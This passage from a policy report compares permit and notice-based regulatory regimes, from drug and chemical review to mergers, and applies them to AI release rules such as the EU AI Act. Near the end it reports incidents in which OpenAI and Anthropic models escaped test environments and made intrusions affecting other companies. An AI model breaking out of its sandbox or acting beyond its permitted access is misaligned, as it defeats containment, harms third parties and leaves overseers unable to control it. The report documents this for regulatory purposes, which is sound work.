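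The absence of a drug sometimes spared patients harm. Peltzman's examples included practolol, a heart drug sold in Britain. British doctors later discovered that it could damage the eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s.

None of these studies isolates the effect of changing the default when the FDA stayed silent, because Congress introduced that change together with proof of effectiveness and control over trials. The default may have been the smallest of the three changes. According to Grabowski and colleagues, the FDA already took about seven months to approve a new drug in 1962, so the 60-day limit can't have been forcing many decisions. The paperwork grew much faster than the waiting time. Seidman cites a 1958 Parke-Davis drug that needed a 430-page application and a 1968 anaesthetic that needed about 72,000 pages, although the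 two drugs may have needed different amounts of testing anyway.

A permit office can also speed up approvals while keeping its power to refuse. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that the United States benefited greatly from the faster approval of vaccines in 2020. It also finds that after Congress reduced barriers for generic drugs in 2017, many more manufacturers entered the market and prices fell.

### Chemicals and the need for evidence before tests

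The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required a company to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before making or importing a new chemical. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, explained in 1994 that the notice described the chemical's molecular structure and expected uses. If the EPA did not act in time, the company could go ahead.

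The EPA could order a company to test a chemical, but first it had to find that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that companies would produce it in large quantities and expose many people to it. For most new chemicals, the evidence of risk could only have come from the tests the agency wanted to order. A company that did no testing had no bad results to disclose and gave the EPA little reason to intervene.

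GAO reported in 2005 that companies generally didn't test new chemicals voluntarily, and the EPA estimated that only about 15% of notices included any health or safety data. The EPA instead predicted toxicity with models that compared each new chemical with similar ones already tested. GAO concluded that this gave limited assurance of finding the risks before a chemical came into use. An EPA official replied that the models erred on the side of caution. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, complained that the EPA treated a lack of evidence of harm as evidence of safety.

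By 2005 the EPA's reviews had led to some action on about 3,500 of the 32,000 new chemicals in its files. In many of these cases the company withdrew its notice after officials indicated that they planned restrictions, much as some companies withdrew securities filings in the 1930s. The EPA could therefore intervene fairly often with little evidence. But nobody knows how many of the remaining chemicals it should have restricted, because most of them had no test data.

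Once a chemical was in use, the EPA could do much less about it. Around 62,000 chemicals were already on the market when the agency began its reviews in 1979. By 2005 it had required testing for fewer than 200 of them and had restricted five chemicals or groups of chemicals. It spent ten years preparing a ban on most uses of asbestos. In 1991 a federal appeals court overturned most of the ban, partly because the agency had not shown that a less burdensome rule would be inadequate.

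In 2016 Congress changed the law so that the EPA must formally determine each new chemical's risk before a company can manufacture it, according to GAO. If the agency has too little information to decide, it must restrict the chemical. It can also order tests without first showing that there is a risk. The review period is still 90 days. If the EPA misses the deadline, it must refund the company's fee, but the company still has to wait for the determination.

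The EPA has missed most of its deadlines. It completed 1,163 reviews between 2017 and 2022, according to GAO figures reported in the National Law Review. It typically finished less than 10% of them within 90 days, and the share that took 181 days or more ranged from 53% to 90%. GAO returned to the subject in January 2025 and interviewed 19 manufacturers, but cautioned that their views could not be generalized to the whole industry.

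EPA officials say they lack staff, so the same law might have caused much less delay with more funding. But the law also causes some of the delay, because it still doesn't require companies to submit a minimum set of tests. Drug companies spend years on trials before they apply, whereas a chemical company can file a notice with almost no data, and the EPA must then reach a formal conclusion about the substance. A permit law for AI would risk the same delays if developers could apply before finishing their safety tests.

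Delays are much easier to count than the harm they may prevent. The American Chemistry Council (2026), an industry group, publishes a running tally of overdue notices. Nobody can count the illnesses avoided, because nobody will find out whether a restricted chemical would have caused cancer in 30 years. The available evidence on the 2016 law is therefore mostly about its drawbacks.

### Notification for crop trials

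The Agriculture Department moved in the opposite direction, from permits to notice. Since 1987 it had required a permit for field trials of most genetically engineered plants, to keep experimental plants from spreading or mixing with ordinary crops. In 1993 it allowed developers of six familiar crops, including maize, cotton and soybeans, to use a shorter notification procedure. In 1997 it extended that procedure to most other plants. Plants engineered to make medicines still needed a permit.

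A permit for a trial could take 120 days, but the department aimed to answer a notification within 30. The developer still could not begin the trial until the department answered. With notifications, the department mainly gave up detail. A developer that applied for a permit had to explain how it would contain the plants, but one that filed a notification only had to certify that it would meet general standards.

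By the end of the 1990s, developers were using notifications for well over 90% of trials. The department authorised four field releases in 1985 and 1,194 in 2002. Simpler paperwork may have encouraged some of these releases, but the first engineered crops went on sale in the mid-1990s and proved profitable, so seed companies would surely have run many more trials even under the old rules.

An audit published by the department's inspector general in December 2005 found that officials did not review the containment plans of developers that used notifications. After authorising a trial, officials didn't always find out exactly where the developer had planted it, or whether it had planted anything. An agency can't inspect a trial or order the developer to destroy the plants if it doesn't know where the trial is.

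The auditors found that the department also failed to follow up on trials that had permits. The company ProdiGene had a permit for its trial of maize engineered to make a medicine, but in 2002 the maize got into soybeans in Nebraska, and the government had about 500,000 bushels destroyed. In 2006, traces of an experimental Bayer rice turned up in the commercial supply, years after its trials had ended. Investigators never established how it got there, and Bayer agreed in 2011 to pay farmers up to $750 million. An AI regulator could make the same mistake under either regime by examining a model before release and then losing track of what the developer did with it.

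In 2020 the department abolished notifications and required a permit for every trial it regulated. At the same time it exempted many plants altogether, including some whose genetic changes could have been produced by conventional breeding. Developers could decide for themselves whether a plant qualified.

A federal judge in California struck down the whole rule in December 2024, after farm and environmental groups sued. He found that the department had not adequately explained the exemptions. The department's earlier rules came back into force, including notifications. The permit requirement, which had taken effect in April 2021, lasted less than four years because the department had adopted it in the same rule as the exemptions. That is too short to measure its effect on events as rare as escapes. An AI agency that wanted to combine strict permits with broad exemptions would be safer adopting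 them in separate rules.

### Futures contracts and the Kalshi case

A futures contract sets a price now for a later sale of something such as wheat or oil. Before 2000, an exchange needed approval from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) to offer each new contract. Under the Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000, an exchange can certify that a contract complies with the law, send the CFTC the terms, and open trading on the next business day. Exchanges may still ask for approval but rarely do.

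By the CFTC's count, federal regulators approved fewer than 800 contracts between 1922 and 2000, about 10 a year, while exchanges certified more than 12,000 between 2000 and the end of 2017, about 700 a year.

The law can't have caused all of this increase. Until the 1970s federal regulators covered only certain farm products, so the early decades lower the average. Electronic trading later made it very cheap to list a contract, and exchanges now list many that differ only in the place or date of delivery. Most new contracts attract little trading, so the benefit to the public grew much less than the number of listings.

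Self-certification has not entirely removed the CFTC's informal influence. In December 2017 two Chicago exchanges certified bitcoin futures only after weeks of discussion with the commission's staff, who had persuaded them to demand larger deposits from traders. Still, exchanges depend on the regulator's goodwill much less than companies selling shares do, because those companies have to amend their filings at the last minute and risk starting a new waiting period.

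The CFTC kept some power to stop a contract. In 2010 Congress allowed it to prohibit contracts on the outcome of events involving terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or illegal activity if it found them contrary to the public interest. Kalshi, an exchange that specialises in contracts on events, tested this power in June 2023 by certifying contracts that would pay out according to which party controlled each house of Congress.

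The CFTC opened a 90-day review of Kalshi's election contracts, and Kalshi held them back. In September 2023 the commission prohibited the contracts, reasoning that betting on elections was a kind of gaming and was illegal in many states. Kalshi sued, and a year later Judge Jia Cobb ruled in its favour. She held that the law referred to the event behind a contract, and that elections are neither gaming nor illegal activity.

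The CFTC appealed and asked the court to keep the contracts off the market in the meantime. An appeals panel halted trading for about three weeks while it considered the request. The panel refused on 2 October 2024 because the CFTC had not shown that the public would suffer irreparable harm. The CFTC could ask again if evidence of harm appeared. Trading resumed a month before the presidential election, and the CFTC dropped its appeal in May 2025.

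An AI regulator with a similar power could hold back a lawful model for so long that the developer wins its case only after the model has lost most of its value. Kalshi waited almost 16 months from certification to the October ruling, while a leading AI model typically loses its lead in seven weeks.

The regulator could also be unable to stop a product it believes is dangerous. The CFTC feared that betting would damage confidence in elections, but it had no evidence that it had, and could hardly get any while the contracts were off the market. An AI regulator that tried to stop an unreleased model would have the same difficulty unless the law let it rely on laboratory tests. It would also need a broadly worded power, because Kalshi won mainly on the meaning of "gaming", and a list of forbidden AI capabilities would lead to similar disputes.

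Who runs the agency matters as much as the wording of the law. In January 2025 Kalshi certified contracts on sporting events, which look far more like gaming than election contracts do. The commission, by then under new leadership, did not block them, so state gambling regulators tried to.

### What before-and-after comparisons can show

Before-and-after figures are most reliable for what an agency controls and records. GAO could establish that the EPA was missing its deadlines without a comparison country. Similarly, the rise in FDA approval times from seven months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967 is good evidence that reviews became slower, whatever the reason.

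The effect of a change of regime on an industry is harder to isolate, because legislators usually act in response to something that may also have affected the industry. Thalidomide led to the 1962 amendments and made doctors warier at the same time. Crop regulators relaxed their rules after several years of trials had made them more confident, and the same experience encouraged companies to run more trials.

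A comparison with another country can remove some of these influences, as Grabowski and colleagues showed with Britain. It would work less well for AI because developers sell the same model around the world. A strict American permit law could delay releases even in countries that had no such law, and the comparison would then understate the law's effect.

Rare disasters are the hardest outcome to study. Suppose a notice regime carries a 4% chance of catastrophe each year, and permits would halve it. The chance of 20 years without a catastrophe would be 44% with notice and 67% with permits. Two decades without one would therefore be only weak evidence that permits had worked, even though they would have prevented a great deal of expected harm.

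Under a notify-and-halt law, a regulator could get better evidence by choosing some models at random for a review as long and thorough as a permit office would conduct, while giving the rest only the usual short examination. If the long reviews found serious dangers that the short ones had missed, Congress wouldn't have to wait for a catastrophe to learn roughly how much protection it was giving up.

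## Products and places where both regimes run side by side

American regulators run both regimes at once for insurance rates, drugs and mergers, and two kinds of permit for medical devices. Comparing two regimes over the same years removes some of the problems of before-and-after studies, since a scandal or a recession affects both sides. But legislators tend to require approval where they expect the most trouble, so products under the stricter regime would probably have had more trouble anyway. All four comparisons have some version of this problem.

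### Insurance rates

A car or home insurer has to file its rates, the prices it charges for cover, in most states where it does business. In a *prior approval* state, it can't charge a new rate until the regulator approves it. In a *file and use* state, it can charge a new rate as soon as it files, but the regulator may disapprove the rate later. PropertyCasualty360's *Regulation of Rating Laws* (2014) also describes states with a "deemer" period, after which a rate counts as approved if the regulator hasn't disapproved it.

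The label "prior approval" can be misleading. A table in Insurance Journal (2008) classes Alabama as a prior approval state, but a rate there counts as approved if the regulator doesn't respond within 30 days, which makes it closer to a notify-and-halt regime. California, also a prior approval state, approves rates by default after a deadline too. Its regulators commonly ask insurers to waive the deadline, and insurers often agree, much as companies selling shares file delaying amendments to keep their registrations from taking effect automatically.

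Some states use different regimes for different kinds of insurance. According to NAIC's *Rate Filing Methods for Property/Casualty Insurance, Workers' Compensation, Title* (2025), Connecticut requires prior approval when a medical malpractice insurer raises rates by 7.5% or more. Workers' compensation rates take effect after a 30-day wait, and some personal insurance rates can change by up to 6% on the day of filing. An AI law could similarly require approval for a large jump in capability but only notice for a minor update.

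Supporters of prior approval argue that it keeps prices down. The Consumer Federation of America (2008) compared car insurance rates in every state except the one that set rates itself, and found that rates rose more the weaker a state's regulation was. In the fifteen states with prior approval, they rose by 54% between 1989 and 2005, about as much as consumer prices in general.

California's rates rose by only 12.9%. If the 54% is a simple average, leaving California out would raise it only to about 57%, so California alone doesn't explain the result, though other differences between the states might. The 1988 ballot measure that brought prior approval to California also ordered insurers to cut their prices, and in the same year the state's supreme court made it harder for accident victims to sue other drivers' insurers. Both changes would have held prices down even without any review of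 new rates.

Insurers replied that prior approval reduces the number of companies in a state and keeps rates high by discouraging competition, according to Insurance Journal's *Prior Approval Study Off-base, Industry Says* (2008). Both sides had a stake in the answer, but the economist Scott Harrington made a fairer comparison in 2002 by measuring prices against the claims insurers paid, since insurance should cost more where accidents do. He found that prior approval made little difference to average car insurance prices on this measure between 1972 and 1998. However, prices were more volatile relative to claims under prior approval, perhaps because regulators who resist small increases eventually have to allow large ones. More drivers also ended up in the pools that states arrange for people no insurer wants.

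*Pricing of Climate Risk Insurance* (Oh, Sen and Tenekedjieva, 2022) measured how strictly states regulate home insurance rates by comparing the increases insurers wanted with those regulators allowed. Earlier measures relied on each state's filing procedure, which may not reflect how hard it is to get a rate approved. The paper found that after losses, insurers in stricter states changed rates less often and by smaller amounts, and made up for it by raising rates in less strict states.

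The forthcoming *Journal of Finance* version of their paper also compares places on either side of state borders, where the risk of a storm or fire should be similar. It finds that rates and risks diverge in the long run and that insurers leave highly regulated states more often. State Farm, for example, stopped accepting new home insurance customers in California in May 2023, citing construction costs, growing disaster risk and the price of reinsurance.

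The main confounder is risk. Voters demand strict rate control where insurance is becoming expensive, which is also where insurers are most tempted to leave. The border comparison partly addresses this. The measure of strictness also has a weakness, because an insurer that expects to be refused may ask for more than it wants.

These findings concern strictness more than what happens by default when a regulator does not respond. The Insurance Research Council's *Rate Regulation in Personal Auto Insurance* found that getting car insurance rates approved became more cumbersome between 2010 and 2023 under every type of regime. A slow or hostile regulator can make file and use resemble prior approval. Since a high premium is very different from a dangerous product, the lesson for AI is mostly about spillovers. A strict state could lose access to a model, or its rules could raise costs for users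 elsewhere.

### Clinical trials and clinical holds

The FDA applies both regimes to the same drug, at different stages. A company that wants to test a new drug on people files an investigational new drug (IND) application. It may begin the trial 30 days later unless the FDA imposes a *clinical hold*, which FDA's *IND Application Procedures* defines as an order to delay a proposed trial or suspend one under way. The company needs the FDA's approval before it can sell the drug.

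The FDA can put a trial on hold if the company's filing contains too little information to assess the risk. It doesn't first have to show that the drug is dangerous, so it avoids the problem the EPA had with untested chemicals. The company therefore has to produce evidence, even though the trial can begin if the FDA doesn't respond.

Larissa Lapteva and Anne Pariser of the FDA examined all 1,410 initial filings that the agency's drug centre received in fiscal year 2013. The centre put 125 of them (8.9%) on hold within the first 30 days. The most common reason was the drug's chemistry or manufacture, followed by the trial's design and then animal results.

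More than half of the held filings became active within a year. FDA's *How do clinical holds impact drug development programs?* reports that 76% of those for rare diseases did, and 45% of those for common ones. Most holds on rare-disease drugs were therefore delays. The figures don't show how many people the holds protected, because some of the filings that stayed on hold may have involved dangerous drugs, while others may have come from companies that ran out of money or interest.

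The share of filings that the FDA's centre for biological products, such as vaccines and gene therapies, put on hold fell from 26% in fiscal 2021 to 22%, then 13%, and then 8.4% by the third quarter of fiscal 2024, according to RAPS's *Convergence* (2024). An FDA official attributed the fall to earlier talks with companies, new procedures for issuing holds and staff training. Staff at the centre must try to settle a problem with the company before issuing a hold, unless patients face an immediate and serious risk. The fall may mean that companies fixed more problems beforehand, or that reviewers accepted more risk.

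The drug centre issued 380 holds in fiscal 2022, 259 on whole trials and 121 on parts of trials. Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* called this a 12-year high and named reviewers' workload as one factor in holds. A reviewer who can't resolve a question by day 30 can let the trial start or stop it, and stopping it is safer for her. So a busy regulator in a notify-and-halt regime doesn't always err towards release.

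A hold also means that a company can no longer start a trial just because the FDA hasn't objected. Archived FDA guidance gives the agency 30 days to review the company's full response to the hold, but even if that time runs out, the company can't start until the agency tells it to go ahead. An AI law could similarly require a developer whose model had failed one review to wait for the regulator's approval before releasing a revised version, however long the regulator took to reply.

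By comparison, the FDA approves roughly 60% of applications to market a drug (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020, *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*). An early trial may involve a few dozen consenting volunteers under medical supervision, whereas an approved drug may reach millions of people. The FDA also has far more evidence when it decides whether to approve a drug, including evidence that some drugs don't work. Because of these differences, the two rates don't show that permits are four or five times as strict as notice.

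Some European countries have also required permission for trials. British regulators authorised the 2006 trial of TGN1412, which left six men with multiple organ failure, and French regulators authorised a trial in Rennes in which a volunteer died in 2016. People have died in American trials too, and such disasters are too rare to show which regime is safer.

The two stages do offer a model for AI, close to the beta test that Guerreiro and colleagues recommend. Regulators could require notice before a small, monitored test, when mistakes would affect few people, and approval before general release. This would suit only hosted models, because a developer can't limit who uses published weights.

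### Decisions made just before a deadline

Approval systems can also have deadlines. Since 1992 drug companies have paid the FDA fees, and in return the agency has promised to decide most applications by a set date. In 2008 its target was to decide 90% of new drug applications within 10 months, and fees covered about half of the $680 million it spent on reviewing them, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. If the FDA missed a deadline, the company still couldn't sell the drug, but if the FDA missed too many, it could lose some of the money that paid its reviewers.

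In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported that 14% of the drugs the FDA approved shortly before a deadline later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the strongest kind on an American drug label. The figure for other drugs was 3%.

The FDA couldn't reproduce the figures. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that one of its officials, Douglas Throckmorton, also said the vast majority of new drugs were approved at or just before the deadline. If he was right, the study had put many drugs in the wrong group or defined "just before" more narrowly than he did. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black box warnings, but said some were also missing from the FDA's records. In the corrected figures for 1993 to 2005, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near the deadline had problems, compared with 5% of the other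 226.

Those percentages represent about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. If four of the 13 had belonged in the other group, the rates would have been about 11% and 7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The result therefore depended heavily on a few disputed dates and warnings.

In a later, larger analysis, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) first examined the timing of approvals for 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. They estimated that an urgently needed drug with a six-month deadline, if still under review, was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. From the sixth month to the eighth, that likelihood fell nearly twelvefold. Drugs submitted before the deadlines existed showed no such peak.

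Carpenter and colleagues compared the safety of drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with that of drugs approved at other times. Among 337 drugs, those approved just before a deadline had about 3.3 times the odds of a later black box warning and about 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. They suggested that haste cut short the final discussions, in which reviewers settle a drug's label and the warnings for doctors.

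The main confounder is the difficulty of the decision. Reviewers can approve obviously safe drugs early, so the doubtful ones may still be under review as the deadline approaches. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease, the drug's novelty and whether its review had priority, but no adjustment fully captures a reviewer's doubts. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argued that the analysis still omitted obvious confounders and contained clear errors. With corrected data and other controls, they found no robust or statistically significant link. Lanthier and Nardinelli had been among the FDA's earlier critics of the research, so each side was defending its own work.

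Cohen and colleagues avoided this dispute by studying deadlines that no law imposes. In data from the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, regulators approved 18.6% of drugs in December, compared with about 8% if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Approvals also rose at the ends of months and before national holidays, such as Thanksgiving in the United States and the Lunar New Year in Asian countries.

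Drugs approved in these rushes had more reported side effects, including deaths. By several measures these drugs were no more complex than others, and companies didn't seem to time their applications to get a decision in December. This makes haste a more plausible explanation than complexity. But side effects are underreported, and more popular drugs get more reports. Cohen and colleagues also couldn't measure how much patients gained from the approvals, so they don't claim that the rush left people worse off overall.

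A deadline can change decisions even if missing it doesn't trigger automatic approval. The FDA's targets never allowed a company to sell a drug without approval, yet approvals still bunched before them. An AI permit office that promised an answer in 60 days might therefore make many of its worst decisions in the last week. The 2008 study, as quoted in Psychiatric Times, advises relying more on staff and less on deadlines. Cohen and colleagues propose a "holding tank", in which some drugs approved during busy periods get another review before final permission. An AI regulator could do the same for a model that staff cleared in the final days of a waiting period, if the law let it extend the wait.

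### Medical devices that resemble older ones

Most new medical devices that need FDA review reach the American market through *clearance*, also called premarket notification or the 510(k) process. The maker must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, known as the *predicate*, but rarely has to run a clinical trial. Most of the riskiest devices, such as heart valves, need *premarket approval*, which requires clinical evidence that the device itself is safe and effective.

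Despite its name, premarket notification is a permit system rather than a notify-and-halt regime. The maker can't sell the device until the FDA has found it equivalent to one already on the market, so the device can't be sold if the agency doesn't respond. Clearance through notification and premarket approval are both permits, and they differ in that clearance requires less evidence.

Critics of clearance often cite its share of recalls, which isn't adjusted for how many devices took each route. In 2011 Diana Zuckerman, Paul Brown and Steven Nissen examined 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 in which the FDA thought a device could cause serious harm or death. The FDA had cleared 71% of these devices and approved 19%. The figures below are for devices that reached the market between 2008 and 2017, which researchers followed for at least two years.

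| | Clearance | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
| Later recalled | 3,012 | 84 |
| Share of all recalls | 97% | 3% |
| Share of these devices recalled | 11% | 27% |

Cleared devices account for nearly all the recalls because they make up nearly all the devices. But an approved device was more than twice as likely to be recalled as a cleared one, and the gap was wider for the most serious recalls.

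These rates don't show that full approval makes devices more dangerous. The FDA sends devices to premarket approval because they are risky, and a faulty heart valve is more likely to kill a patient than a faulty thermometer. Approved devices also face closer monitoring after sale, so their faults may be easier to find. A recall can mean anything from a new label to removing an implant, and a maker won't recall a device for a fault it hasn't noticed. To measure the effect of the regime, researchers would need similar devices that took different routes, but the rules allow few of those.

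A study of 156 cleared devices that had the most serious kind of recall between 2017 and 2021 found that 44.1% had predicates with the same kind of recall. Becker's Hospital Review's *2 studies note potential flaws in FDA device approvals* opens by claiming that more than two in five of all cleared devices had such predicates. The share could be much lower among the thousands of cleared devices that were never recalled.

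There is better evidence against judging a device by its resemblance to an older one. DePuy's ASR XL hip, a metal ball in a metal socket, reached American patients through clearance. DePuy recalled it in 2010 after many failed early. Brent Ardaugh and colleagues later traced its predicates, and the predicates of those predicates, through 95 devices over more than five decades. Small changes at each step can add up to a large one. If every new AI model could be up to 10% more capable than its predicate, the tenth in the chain could be 2.6 times as capable as the original. A law with a quick route for similar models should therefore require comparison with the last model that had a full review.

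Full approval also misses many faults. More than a third of the high-risk therapeutic devices approved over the past decade later had serious recalls, according to Craven (2026), in *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*. The researchers found no consistent features that would have identified those devices in advance. MedTech Dive reported that high-risk devices modified through supplements to their original approval had a 28% higher risk of recall, though the researchers couldn't show that the changes were the cause.

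For AI-enabled devices, the evidence a maker provides beforehand does seem to matter. Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026) studied 903 FDA-authorised devices and found more recalls among those with missing information about clinical studies. Makers that leave out this information may also be less careful in other ways, so requiring it might reduce recalls by less than this comparison suggests.

### Mergers

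Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a merger above a certain size must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, and usually wait 30 days. They can then merge unless one of the agencies makes a *second request*, a demand for many more documents. A second request extends the wait until 30 days after the companies have supplied the documents. A full investigation often takes most of a year.

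If the agency still objects, it has to ask a court to stop the merger. It bears the burden of proof, and it sometimes loses. In 2018, a judge let AT&T buy Time Warner after the Justice Department went to trial to block the deal.

The agencies investigate very few mergers in depth. In the year to September 2021, companies notified 3,520 deals and the agencies made second requests in 65 of them, or 1.8%. The following year they did so in 47 of 3,152 deals, or 1.5%. Most of the deals raised no obvious concern, since many involved companies that didn't compete.

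Mergers in some industries also need a permit. A broadcaster or phone company must persuade the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) that transferring its licences would serve the public interest. In July 2018 the FCC sent Sinclair's purchase of Tribune Media, another owner of television stations, to a hearing, and Tribune abandoned the deal three weeks later. The companies couldn't complete the merger during the hearing process, which would have been long, so the FCC stopped the deal without having to prove anything in court.

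Yet permit agencies rarely refuse mergers formally either. The Federal Reserve received 3,819 merger applications from banks between 2006 and 2017 and denied none, but applicants withdrew about one in eight. We can learn little about the two regimes by comparing these figures with those for other mergers, because the Federal Reserve and the FCC consider more than competition and oversee industries with unusual rules.

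*Stealth Consolidation* (2019), by the economist Thomas Wollmann, uses a sharper comparison. In 2001 Congress raised the deal size above which companies had to notify the antitrust agencies from $15 million to $50 million. The agencies could still challenge smaller mergers, but they had to find them on their own. Notified deals fell from 4,926 in fiscal 2000 to 1,187 in fiscal 2002, although the end of the dot-com boom accounts for some of the drop.

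Wollmann therefore compared newly exempt deals with larger ones that still required notice, and mergers between competitors with mergers between companies in different industries. Investigations of the newly exempt deals fell almost to zero. Among those deals, mergers between competitors then became more common relative to other mergers. This didn't happen among the larger deals. The recession can't easily explain that pattern, because it would have affected both kinds of merger. Another change could explain it if it favoured only small mergers between competitors and began at about the same time.

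This is strong evidence that a power to halt loses most of its effect without notice. It doesn't prove that the additional mergers did harm, since some may have made the companies more efficient. Wollmann later found that kidney dialysis chains had bought local rivals through deals too small to require notice, and that patients' outcomes worsened.

For AI, the threshold that decides which models require notice may matter as much as the power to stop them. A developer that keeps its training just below a computing threshold would not have to give notice, like companies whose mergers fell below $50 million.

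### Few orders and many informal changes

A low rate of halts doesn't by itself show whether products are sound, firms have dropped the bad ones in advance, or nobody is looking. Wollmann's result is useful because companies changed which mergers they attempted once they no longer had to give notice. That suggests the notices had been deterring some mergers, even though the agencies looked closely at fewer than one in fifty.

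Many changes also happen before any official decision. Trial sponsors revise their plans after talking to FDA reviewers, and banks withdraw applications they expect to lose. Merging companies can withdraw and refile their notice, which gives the agency another 30 days and may avoid a second request. Securities examiners obtained changes in a similar way, so an AI regulator will probably do most of its work through conversations too.

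Settling cases without a stop order makes the regulator more effective than its record of orders suggests, but it also hides mistakes. A developer might weaken a useful feature because an official raised a concern that the official could never have proved. An AI law could require the regulator to record each withdrawal, each change made at its request, and the reason for it, and to publish the totals. Researchers could then count cases that a list of stop orders would miss.

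Limited review capacity is a bigger problem for a short waiting period than for a permit. Merger notices more than doubled between fiscal 2020 and fiscal 2021. In August 2021 the FTC said it couldn't fully investigate every deal in time and began sending some companies letters warning that its investigation remained open although the waiting period was ending. The companies could complete their mergers at the risk that the FTC would sue later, but by then it might have to separate businesses that had already combined.

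A regulator with enough staff for an average month can still run short of time. Suppose developers file three models a month on average, at random, and the regulator can examine four. In about 18% of months, more than four models will arrive. If the waiting period expires before staff can catch up, about 11% of all models will go unexamined. With enough staff to examine six a month, that figure falls to just under 2%.

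Real filings would probably bunch more than this, because developers often answer a rival's release with their own. Under a permit regime, the extra models would wait until the next month, whether or not they were dangerous. A second-request power would let staff skim every notice and extend the wait only for the models that worried them. But they would still have to read each notice before its deadline, and each notice would need enough evidence for staff to spot those models quickly.

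## AI release rules now in force

American merger law combines notice, a fixed waiting period and a power to go to court. No major AI rule in force in December 2026 has all three. The table classifies each rule by what happens if officials do nothing and by who has to prove what.

| Rule | What the developer files | When | Silence | Burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's registration | Security assessment and test results | Before public launch | Blocks | Developer must satisfy the regulator |
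| EU AI Act | Notice of the model's size, then a risk report | Notice within two weeks, report by release | Permits | Commission must justify a halt |
| US order of June 2026 | Access to the model, if the developer agrees | Up to 30 days before partners get it | Permits | None, because the order gives no power to halt |
| California's SB 53 | Public report on the model | By release | Permits | None, for the same reason |
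| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Public report on the model | By release | Permits | None, for the same reason |

### Notice and recall in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, meaning their capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the EU threshold or of learning that it will.

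Ten thousand chips of the kind described earlier would reach that threshold in about 12 days, so the notice can be due long before the model is finished. The Commission learns from the notice how big the model is, but little about what it can do. The developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but it has to substantiate this claim.

Developers can sign a Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. By the time a signatory puts a model on the market, it must give a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report sets out the developer's tests, its safeguards and its reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. The full report can follow up to 15 business days later if the developer supplies an interim version and the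 office believes the developer is acting in good faith.

The Commission might have heard about Heron months before day 0 and then received the test results on the day the model was released to the public. The Act sets no waiting period for officials to read the results.

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself if those documents are insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. Article 93 then lets it require safeguards if the evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model under the same article.

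The withdrawal clause lets the Commission act where "necessary and appropriate" and sets no standard of proof of its own. A developer challenging a recall in court would surely argue that it requires at least as much evidence as a lesser measure. Officials also seem to see recall as a last resort. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

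The penalty for ignoring a recall is a fine. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. For a developer with sales of €40 billion a year, the maximum would be €1.2 billion. A company whose leading model earned more than that in a few weeks might be tempted to pay the fine.

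### The Commission's first four months

So far the Commission has only requested information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as the 29th. One set of requests covered security, testing by outside experts and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, so most of the requests were about copyright and transparency rather than catastrophic risk.

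On 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents in which their models had escaped from test environments. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which of them had happened in Europe and which models had caused them. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that the companies had filed incident reports as the law requires, but that these didn't give the Commission an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

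A duty to report covers only what the developer has noticed, which is a problem for any regime that relies on notice. Anthropic found its first three intrusions only after reviewing more than 140,000 of its own test runs, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*.

The incidents also exposed a dispute about how early the Act applies. It generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx reports that experts therefore think the Act doesn't cover these incidents. A Commission official told Euronews that it could apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market. If the experts are right, the Commission can do very little about an unreleased model that is attacking other companies, even though it can recall one that customers are using.

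By mid-October the Commission had found no breach and imposed no sanction. In November, Virkkunen still described investigations as a possible next step.

### China's registration of public services

China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. Anyone who offers the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Officials have applied this requirement to public chatbots in general. The Chinese word for the filing, *bei'an*, ordinarily means putting something on record, so the rule as written looks like a notice requirement.

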